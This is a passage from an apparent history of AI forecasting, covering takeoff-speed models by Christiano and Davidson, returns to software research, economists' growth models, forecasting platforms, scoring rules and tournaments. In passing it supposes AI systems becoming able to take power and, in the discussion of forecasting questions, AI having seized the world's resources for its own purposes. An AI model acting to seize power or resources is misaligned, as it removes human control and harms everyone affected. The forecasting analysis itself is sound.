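People in the debate also used "slow" and "fast" to mean different things. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as quoted by AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Forecasters could not easily apply these definitions because they had no agreed way to tell when a takeoff had started or finished.

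In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a test based on economic statistics. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the four-year period did not have to end first, any growing economy would pass. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth the world economy has experienced, and many readers objected to the name. But anyone with output figures could apply his test, and AI Impacts could search the historical record for precedents.

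Christiano expected the four-year doubling because it is usually easier to build a worse version of something. If a slightly worse version of AGI would be almost as useful, someone will build it first and the economy will change before AGI arrives. He thought the best argument against this was that chimpanzees are slightly worse versions of people and have achieved very little. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. He later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%.

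The test has two drawbacks for decision-makers. It cannot produce a result until the economy is already growing several times faster than it ever has, and output may be a poor measure of what AI can do. Regulation or slow adoption could hold back growth while AI systems became capable of taking power or doing most research. By December 2026 neither kind of doubling had occurred, so the test had not yet produced a result.

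### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy turned the argument into a simulation in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He credited Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, with introducing many of the core ideas. He also described his model as a version of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with quantitative predictions, so the blog debate's influence on Open Philanthropy's work is well documented.

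Davidson measured takeoff by AI's abilities rather than by economic growth. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI systems. Workers earn roughly half of the world's $100 trillion annual output, so AI that could do a fifth of their work at the start of takeoff would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admitted that the 20% threshold was fairly arbitrary.

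He then divided a distance by a speed. The distance was the increase in effective training compute needed to go from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The evidence was weak and conflicting. OpenAI had used about 300 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which implies a factor of about 90,000. Data on human brains suggested that a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", Davidson estimated that a brain ten times as large would add 120 points, and that the equivalent improvement in AI might take only 10 to 100 times as much compute.

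The speed is the annual growth in effective compute for the largest training run. It depends on software efficiency, the computation a dollar buys, and the money developers spend. If people did all the research, Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years. At the 10.7-fold annual growth used in the 2025 update of his model, it would take less than four years, even with no help from AI.

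In Davidson's full model, larger training runs produce AI that can do more of the tasks in hardware and software research, which speeds up that research. Better chips and algorithms then make the next training run larger still. AI also raises GDP, which leaves more money for chips. From past data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields roughly five doublings in computation per dollar, and that each doubling for software research yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

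His result changed considerably as he added these parts:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, people do all the research | 8 |
| Full model, people do all the research | 12 |
| Full model, AI does a growing share | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

Automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The simulations gave a shorter median than Davidson's best-guess inputs, partly because he threw out combinations of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, and this removed many cases with a large distance and a low training requirement. The simulations gave a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about ten months and a 10% chance of one longer than 12.5 years. Davidson's personal range was wider, about four months to 20 years, because he allowed for sudden jumps in ability and for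 delays that the model left out. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI.

With the same training requirements as Cotra's model, the model also gave an earlier median date for AGI, 2043 instead of 2053, mostly because AI systems built before AGI speed up research in the model. For a fixed training requirement, a longer takeoff brings AGI sooner, since useful AI systems appear earlier and have more time to contribute. Christiano had made a similar point about slow takeoff in 2018.

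Davidson gave a good argument against his own result. AI took decades to progress from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, which is a reason for some scepticism about any forecast that it will pass through the human range in most work within ten years. He replied that progress in those games received less investment and no help from AI systems doing AI research, and that the range among paid professionals, which matters for automation, is narrower than the range from amateur to champion. He still considered the question very important for further research.

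Davidson spent about a year on feedback and checks, and the published report thanks 27 people for comments, including Christiano, Yudkowsky, Cotra and several economists. Epoch AI staff programmed the model, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone could change the inputs, according to Epoch's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Few blog arguments get this much checking, but Davidson chose his reviewers, and many already worked on AI risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test takeoff models as adversarially as they would test climate or macroeconomic models.

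Investment may be the weakest part of Davidson's model. He assumed that companies and governments "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending on research and training then grows faster at rates he chose, assumptions he called "hacky". They mattered less to a funder who wanted a rough range of years than they would to an economist, who would expect a model to explain why anyone invests.

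### When software progress speeds itself up

Building chip factories takes years, so the fastest possible takeoff would come from software alone. Whether AI doing software research leads to faster and faster progress depends mostly on one number, the returns to research, *r*. Suppose the level of software, *S*, grows with accumulated research effort, *E*:

*S* = *E*<sup>*r*</sup>

If *r* is 2, doubling the total research ever done makes software four times as efficient. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency, *S*, lets twice as many AI researchers run on those chips, so the research effort added each month is proportional to *S*.

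For software to double, accumulated effort must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new effort as the last. But the researchers supply effort twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2, or 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>, times as long. Doublings therefore get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

Davidson expected the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. If it took exactly a month, ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, would take the following times:

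| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months |

With *r* at 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. Crossing the threshold at 1 makes less difference than people often suggest. At 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes 1,000 times as efficient within about two years. The speed of the first doubling matters as much as whether later ones get shorter. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up research inside AI companies are more relevant to that first doubling than to *r*.

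The formula also helps explain what Christiano was arguing about. If output accelerates smoothly, with each doubling taking a constant fraction of the time the last one took, takeoff is slow by his definition as long as that fraction is at least a quarter. In the software loop, that fraction never falls below a half, however large *r* is. So if output simply followed software, takeoff would be "slow" even with very high returns. For takeoff to be fast, the loop would have to start abruptly, when software is already improving far faster than the economy has been growing. Whether it would start that way depends on how useful AI is before it can do all the research.

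### Estimates of the returns

Davidson's 2023 estimate of 1.25 for *r* relied on a cautious assumption like Cotra's, that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years. Most measurements gave a doubling time of one to two years. With his figures for research spending, a doubling time of one year would have implied an *r* of about 3. When he discussed what would happen after AGI, he said that software was doubling about once a year, so the report is more cautious in its main simulation than in its argument about superintelligence.

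By 2025 Davidson was publishing with Forethought, a research nonprofit. He and Daniel Eth focused on software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months. Their most relevant estimate of *r* came from Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers. The median was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

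Eth and Davidson argued that these figures were too low. Techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training algorithms and might double *r*. Efficiency figures also leave out new abilities, which might double *r* again. Their best guess for *r* was roughly 1 to 4. The image data alone make a value above 1 more likely but do not rule out a lower one. The case for a value well above 1 depends largely on the two adjustments, for which they had much less evidence.

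The data also come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips, so researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. An analysis that attributes all the progress to the number of researchers could therefore overestimate what they would achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson recognised that months-long training runs and limited computing power for experiments could slow progress. They replied that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training need. This is plausible, but it assumes that researchers can learn enough from experiments that use less computing power.

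A related Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, modelled the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software in more detail. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic pointed out that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The critic accepted that crude estimates can be useful, but worried that readers would take the formal presentation as evidence. This risk hardly existed in 2008, because the analogy with chimpanzees used then was clearly not a measurement.

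*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip designs and greater chip production. If the software loop died out because *r* was below 1, one of the others could still sustain acceleration, though probably more slowly because it would involve physical equipment.

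### Economists' growth models

Academic economists had developed their own models before Davidson's. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus of Yale tested economic data for signs of an approaching explosion in growth, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising capital share of income. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His model's results depend mainly on how easily information can substitute for other inputs. If the economy still needs materials and human labour in fairly fixed proportions, cheap computing soon stops adding much.

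In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated output as a combination of many tasks and argued that growth may depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. They also considered cases in which AI takes over research completely and growth becomes explosive, so their model allows for a takeoff without predicting one.

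Davidson used a very similar task model, and his formulas show how much the bottleneck matters. If AI automates a share *x* of tasks, people can move to the remaining ones, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, output rises by at most a factor of

1/(1 − *x*)<sup>1 − 1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *ρ* is a negative number that measures how well one task can substitute for another, and lower values mean tighter bottlenecks. Davidson's best guess was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks would then multiply output by between two and eight, and automating 90% would multiply it by between ten and 1,000. If *ρ* were −2, the upper figure for 90% would be only about 32. Even the tenfold increase depends on people moving immediately to the remaining tasks, which Davidson listed as a limitation of his model.

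The same formula shows why economists find past growth data reassuring. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, the upper limit on output rises by about 3% a year, close to the world's present growth rate. Aghion and his co-authors showed that steady automation can produce steady growth, and two centuries of mechanisation are consistent with this. Davidson tied automation to the size of training runs, so he assumed that AI would take over most of these tasks within a few years, and that assumption produces his takeoff. The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will automate tasks, which the economists' equations don't determine.

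Epoch AI's GATE model, which Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in March 2025, combines the two approaches. One part calculates how compute and algorithms improve AI, another converts those improvements into automated tasks, and a third models the growth of the whole economy. GATE calculates investment from its expected returns, with extra costs for expanding quickly, so it doesn't need Davidson's assumption about a moment when investors realize AI's potential. This method is more satisfying to an economist, but it replaces his guesses about spending with the assumption that investors foresee the returns and act on them.

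### Discipline, audience and parameter values

The two sides share much of their mathematics, so academic discipline doesn't explain the disagreement very well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that previous work on *r* used the "Jones model", named after Charles Jones, one of the economists who emphasised bottlenecks. Hanson, also an economist, thought the economy might one day double every few weeks. But economics probably did affect which evidence people trusted. Nordhaus looked for acceleration in productivity statistics, while Davidson relied on training compute, which could rise a thousandfold before those statistics changed much.

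The intended audience clearly affected how people presented their models, though nothing here shows that it changed anyone's estimate of takeoff speed. Davidson gave separate reading advice to people with different technical backgrounds, and the GATE paper explicitly addresses both economists and the AI community. Both models have interactive versions for readers who reject the default inputs. A reader can get a range of years from either one in minutes. In a comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a later reader called Davidson's model "still (unfortunately)" the best one available, though the AI Futures Project has since built its own for a public audience.

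Different parameter values alone can produce most of the disagreement. In the software loop, changing *r* from 0.5 to 2 shortens the time for ten doublings from 85 years to about three months. Someone's discipline or employer could influence which value they choose, but the same people appear on both sides. Forethought's case for a high *r* uses estimates from Epoch AI, whose staff also programmed Davidson's model. Erdil and Besiroglu commented on that model before they built GATE. Davidson kept using growth models after he left the foundation. In April 2026 he published a working paper on AI research and explosive growth through the National Bureau of Economic Research with Thomas Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, both of whom had commented on his 2023 report.

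Better measurements would probably narrow the disagreement more than another change of setting. The paper calling for experiments attributes the differences between experts to weak evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which cites Davidson's working paper, still leaves to future research an empirical estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes feedback through the wider economy. It also calls for measurements of the returns to research outside periods of steady growth. Existing estimates of *r* come from periods when the number of researchers rose fairly smoothly, but a takeoff would begin with a sudden increase, perhaps tenfold or more.

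## Forecasting platforms and tournaments, 2015 to 2026

Forecasting platforms record whose predictions turn out to be right, which nobody does for the inputs that anyone can change in a growth model. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, publishes questions about the future, lets anyone answer with a probability, and scores the answers once the outcome is known. Manifold is a similar site where users bet play money in a market. The company Good Judgment runs a third site, Good Judgment Open, whose most accurate users can become superforecasters.

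### How a platform makes forecasts comparable

Two survey respondents who give the same date for human-level AI may have different machines in mind. A forecasting platform reduces this problem by giving everyone the same written question and publishing the resolution criteria in advance. It also needs a scoring rule, and a poorly chosen one would encourage people to exaggerate.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (*Y* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>, where *q* is the forecast probability and *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely. If they report 0.8, they will score 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so their expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they report 1, their expected score is 0.20, and if they report 0.5, they will score 0.25 whatever happens.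 In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* has an expected score of (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when they report their true belief, *q* = *p*.

*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists the Brier score alongside the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Unlike the Brier score, the absolute difference can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely should expect a score of 0.32 for reporting 80% but only 0.20 for reporting 100%.

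Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which also reward honesty but penalize confident mistakes much more heavily. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who gave 0% to the outcome that occurred would score minus infinity. If one person gives a 1% chance to an event that then happens and another gives it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus wants good forecasts of unlikely events with serious consequences, so it prefers the logarithmic rule. It also averages each person's score over the time a question is open, which gives forecasters a reason to keep their answers up to date.

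The last step is to combine the answers. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Combining helps because individual errors partly cancel. If two people give 60% and 90% to an event that happens, their Brier scores average 0.085, but their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625.

### AGI as a list of tests

A forecasting platform, unlike a blog, has to define AGI precisely enough to resolve a question about it. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a Metaculus user named Anthony asked when a single system would be able to pass several tests. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* mentions two of them. The system has to solve the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture and without special training, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.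 It must also be able to explain how it works.

Metaculus has a harder question about the first "general AI system", which must meet four requirements. The thresholds below come from the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and a summary in Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?*

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to unmask it, using text, images and audio |
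| Physical skill | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and at least 75% in each subject |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the problems in a set called APPS on the first try |

These tests are much easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but they describe a different milestone. A system could pass all four and still be unable to run a small business for a month, while one that did most office work could fail because it couldn't handle the model car. Sarma and colleagues think such criteria probably make platform dates earlier, which seems right for the knowledge and programming tests. The conversation test could make dates later, because someone has to organise it, and one Manifold trader thought nobody ever would. Judges could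 also unmask many commercial systems by asking for something the developer has trained them to refuse.

The criteria don't remove human judgement either. Metaculus staff decide whether a conversation test was well designed, and whether another robotic task is similar enough to assembling the model Ferrari. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small market on whether the first system to pass will really be AGI, and its price implied a 76% chance that it won't be. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, which is the kind of judgement the tests were meant to replace.

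The Decoder reports that the median forecast for the weakly general system was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year later January 2026. The question was still open after that date, and by the second half of 2026 the median on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. For the harder question, the median was September 2032 in March 2026 and 8 November 2030 by the second half of the year. The middle half of the combined distribution then ran from March 2028 to October 2036, and about 1,900 people had contributed.

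A third Metaculus question, about takeoff, asks for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Its median was 28 months. Added to September 2027, this gives January 2030, ten months before the first "general" AI system is due. Medians do not strictly add, only 357 people answered the takeoff question, and building a model car may be harder for AI than it sounds. But Metaculus scores each question separately, so users don't have to make their forecasts consistent across the whole sequence. Another question, answered by only 35 people, had a median of 7.4% for average annual growth in world output five years after AGI. That is fast by historical standards but well below the 19% needed for output to double in four years.

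### Why scores help less with distant events

There is good evidence that platforms do well on questions that resolve fairly soon. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts, made between hours and years ahead, generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. No one has a comparable record for forecasts made decades ahead, and Anthony's question can stay open until 2200.

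In a real-money prediction market, interest also distorts the price. Suppose a contract will pay $1 in 2045 if AGI exists by then, and everyone in 2026 agrees that this is 80% likely. At 5% annual interest, a dollar due in 19 years is worth 1/1.05<sup>19</sup>, or about $0.40. The contract is worth 0.8 × 0.40, or about $0.32, and anyone who paid more could expect to earn more by leaving the money in the bank. A reader who took the price for a probability would think AGI by 2045 was only 32% likely.

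Analysts could correct for interest if they knew which rate traders used. A price of $0.35 implies a probability of 88% at 5% interest but only 61% at 3%. Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price. At 5% interest, someone who thought the true chance was 90% would value the contract at $0.36, so they would tie up their money for 19 years to gain about one cent in today's terms. AGI might also change interest rates, or what money can buy, before the contract paid out.

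Scoring rules give forecasters no incentive to report their true beliefs about human extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and reports a probability of *q*. If everyone dies, nobody will calculate the forecaster's score. If not, their Brier score will be *q*<sup>2</sup>, and since lower scores are better, the best answer is zero whatever they believe. Metaculus nevertheless has a question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and the combined answer of 168 forecasters was 1%. Many of them may still have answered sincerely.

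### Points, money and prizes

Platforms reward their users in different ways, which affects the questions people answer. Metaculus originally gave points, then introduced new scores, leaderboards and medals in 2023. One leaderboard adds up a forecaster's scores across all questions, so it favours people who make many accurate forecasts. Good Judgment Open compares each forecaster's Brier score with the community's. According to *Scoring Rules*, this encourages people to answer only where they think they know more than the others, while rewarding profit discourages them from answering long-term questions. A market can lend traders money to counter this, but the results then depend heavily on the terms of the loan.

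Forecasters who compete for reputation can answer a question about 2045 without locking up any savings. But they face no penalty for carelessness, and their answers won't improve their standing for decades. Manifold's play money falls between reputation and real money, since traders can run out of it but can't spend it elsewhere.

In the spring of 2026, Manifold had a market that copied the criteria of Metaculus's harder AGI question. Its expected year was about 2036, compared with September 2032 on Metaculus. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of incentives because Manifold's figure is an average and Metaculus's is a median. When a few forecasters expect a very long wait, the average is later than the median, even if forecasters on both sites have the same views.

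Paid tournaments give people a stronger reason to work hard, but the sponsor can't award the prize until it knows who won. The autumn 2026 Metaculus Cup, for example, offers $5,000 for forecasts on weekly batches of topical questions between late August and 1 January. Metaculus (2026) promised another $2,500 if the community beat a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. Such contests can help identify people who are good at forecasting the next few months, but they don't directly test anyone's timeline.

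### What Open Philanthropy bought

In 2019, before Cotra had finished her biological anchors report, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. Forecasters answered 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and competed for accuracy prizes. The same questions ran in parallel on another platform, Hypermind. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the Metaculus results for the foundation. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously.

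Almost all of the questions fell into four groups: scores on AI benchmarks, computing hardware, the number of papers in particular fields, and economic figures such as the market value of technology companies. Questions in each group could be resolved with published numbers. Prieto doubted that some of these numbers tracked AI progress closely. One set of questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, but those machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had none of the graphics chips used to train AI. The number of new papers over six months might depend mainly on conference deadlines.

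This is fairly direct evidence of how a platform's rules shape a forecast. A foundation wanted to know about transformative AI but received forecasts of measurable substitutes, some of them poor ones. The benchmark questions were closest to what it cared about, and on those the forecasters underestimated progress.

The prizes did not produce unusually good forecasts. The average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. A score of zero is no better than treating every value in the range as equally likely. Having more forecasters on a question made no visible difference, perhaps because every question already had at least 25. In a smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020, a group of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77, though on only 11 numerical questions. Choosing the right people may have mattered more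 than paying them, but the higher score could also be due to differences between the questions.

### A tournament of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute tried another approach to questions about the distant future, running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups would agree if they had enough time and a reason to listen to each other.

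Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. People could revise their forecasts throughout, and every team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. Since nobody could score a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded accuracy on short-term questions, persuasive explanations, and correct predictions of what other participants would say.

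The groups hardly converged. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants who were very worried and those who were not also made similar short-term forecasts, so the outcomes of those questions would not show who was right about the long term. They disagreed about how to reason from roughly the same near future to the end of the century, and no scoring rule can test their long-term forecasts until then.

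One tournament question was about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Relying on a person's judgment avoids the artificial tests used on Metaculus, but forecasters then have to predict what that person will decide as well as how the technology will progress.

### A standing panel

The institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. It also surveys members of the public. Murphy and colleagues found that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds. In 2022, AI Impacts had told its respondents to allow about 15 minutes. LEAP panelists also wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers, so readers can examine the reasoning behind the forecasts.

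A panel can also show whether the same people have changed their minds. In 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New recruits could not have caused this rise, but it was modest, and about three-quarters of the participants changed their answers by no more than one point.

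The institute's June 2026 report on that spring survey gives median years for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both medians are conditional on more than half of LEAP panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. On the same condition, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The report's main definition compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote summarizes it more loosely as AI that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The full definition is the better one to quote with the 2050 median.

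LEAP's medians are nearly twenty years later than the Metaculus date of November 2030, although LEAP's definition doesn't require a robot. The difference in milestones could explain much of the gap, because a system can pass a few exams and a conversation test long before it beats strong professionals in every office job. The forecasters also differ, because the institute recruits its panel, whereas Metaculus users choose to answer the AGI question, which may be more interesting to people who expect AGI soon. Nobody can say how much each difference contributes unless both groups answer the same question.

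Settling a question by a vote also changes what a panelist should answer. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks most of the panel will take five years to accept it, should say 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report presented forecasts of how panelists would classify AI progress by 2030 as if they were forecasts of the progress itself. Suppose everyone is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The average forecast for "rapid" votes would be 25%, though nobody would think rapid progress likely. Readers pointed out the error and the institute corrected it, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

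LEAP also includes questions with quick, public answers. In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. These questions will give panelists a track record on AI well before the panel votes on AGI, though the persuasion tournament is a reason not to expect too much from it.

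### The arrival of AI forecasters

Since 2024 Metaculus has run contests between people and AI systems. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the current version, which offers bot developers $175,000 a year in prizes. The main contest lasts four months, and a smaller one starts every two weeks. Metaculus also pays a group of experienced forecasters, its "Pros", to answer some of the questions.

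Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros won:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
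| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' summer lead was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Selection also mattered for the bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, so adding more bots made the combined forecast much worse when most of them were weak.

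In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that a year earlier he had thought AI was far behind the best human forecasters, but that he had changed his mind. At the time, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held half of the top ten places. De Neufville disclosed that he works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

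Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, has the opposite interest. Its *Not So Fast* says that the company has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. It adds that human professionals have beaten the bots by a large margin in all of Metaculus's contests, which was true until the 2026 results. Its objection that such contests use only short-term questions is much stronger. A typical question in the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

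*The copier line* raises a problem that affects both human and AI forecasters. ForecastBench shows participants the current market price for some questions, and 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying it. None demonstrably beat it. A good score on ForecastBench may therefore show only that a system can tell when to keep the market price. Forecasters can't use this strategy to predict the date of AGI, because there is no reliable crowd forecast to copy.

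In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and thinks the remaining task is to find out how far this success extends to other kinds of question. For AGI timelines, AI forecasters mainly speed up the existing method. A system can answer thousands of questions about AGI in an afternoon, but its track record, like a superforecaster's, comes from events that resolved within months.

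### Who gains credibility, and which questions are left out

Expert surveys select people who publish research, while forecasting platforms favor people whose past forecasts were accurate. Metaculus is open to everyone, and an amateur with a good record can outrank a professor. Track records are a better guide than titles, provided that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. Most superforecasters earned their status in geopolitical tournaments, and Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that their advantage there lasted for several years. That advantage may not extend to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had recently underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

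Superforecasters' reputation also gives organisations a reason to argue about what they think. After a LEAP survey in early 2026 on when AI would beat human forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters "bullish" about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's full report was much more nuanced than its blog post. Numerical forecasts are easy to compare, but the organisation that publishes them still decides how to summarise them.

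Some of the most important questions don't fit the tournament format. In the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, which covers forecasts by a successful forecasting team, one commenter wondered whether to ask for the date when humans lose control to AI or for an earlier point of no return. Neither has an obvious test. The commenter suggested Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question on when world energy use will first exceed 130% of every previous year's level. This measure could detect transformative AI even if AI had seized the world's resources for its own purposes and GDP had collapsed, though in that case there would probably be no one scoring the forecasts.

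Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers make little use of forecasts partly because a 20% chance of some event doesn't tell them whether a given action would change that chance. A platform can ask when AGI will arrive if a government requires licences for large training runs, and when it will arrive if not, but it can score only the answer whose condition comes true. Even accurate answers could mislead, because governments are more likely to require licences when AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasters might therefore correctly expect AGI sooner with a licensing law than without one, even if the law would delay it.

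## AI companies: scaling laws, public predictions and private evidence, 2018 to 2026

Before an AI company trains a large model, it has to forecast whether the result will be worth the cost of the chips, electricity and staff. It can check that forecast a few months later, once it has the model. A forecasting platform has to wait much longer to check a predicted date for AGI.

### Forecasting a training run

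In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published a short analysis called "AI and Compute". They estimated the training compute of well-known systems from 2012 onwards, and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, a 300,000-fold increase overall. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop.

The trend amounts to more than elevenfold growth a year, far faster than hardware was getting cheaper. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, as Cotra later assumed, spending on the largest run would have to grow almost ninefold a year to sustain the trend. A company that spent $10 million on a run in 2018 would have needed about $500 billion for one in 2023. "AI and Compute" also left out how much better a larger model would be, which is what a company most needs to know before it raises its budget.

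Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads. They then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. When researchers have plenty of data and choose the best model size for their budget, the loss is

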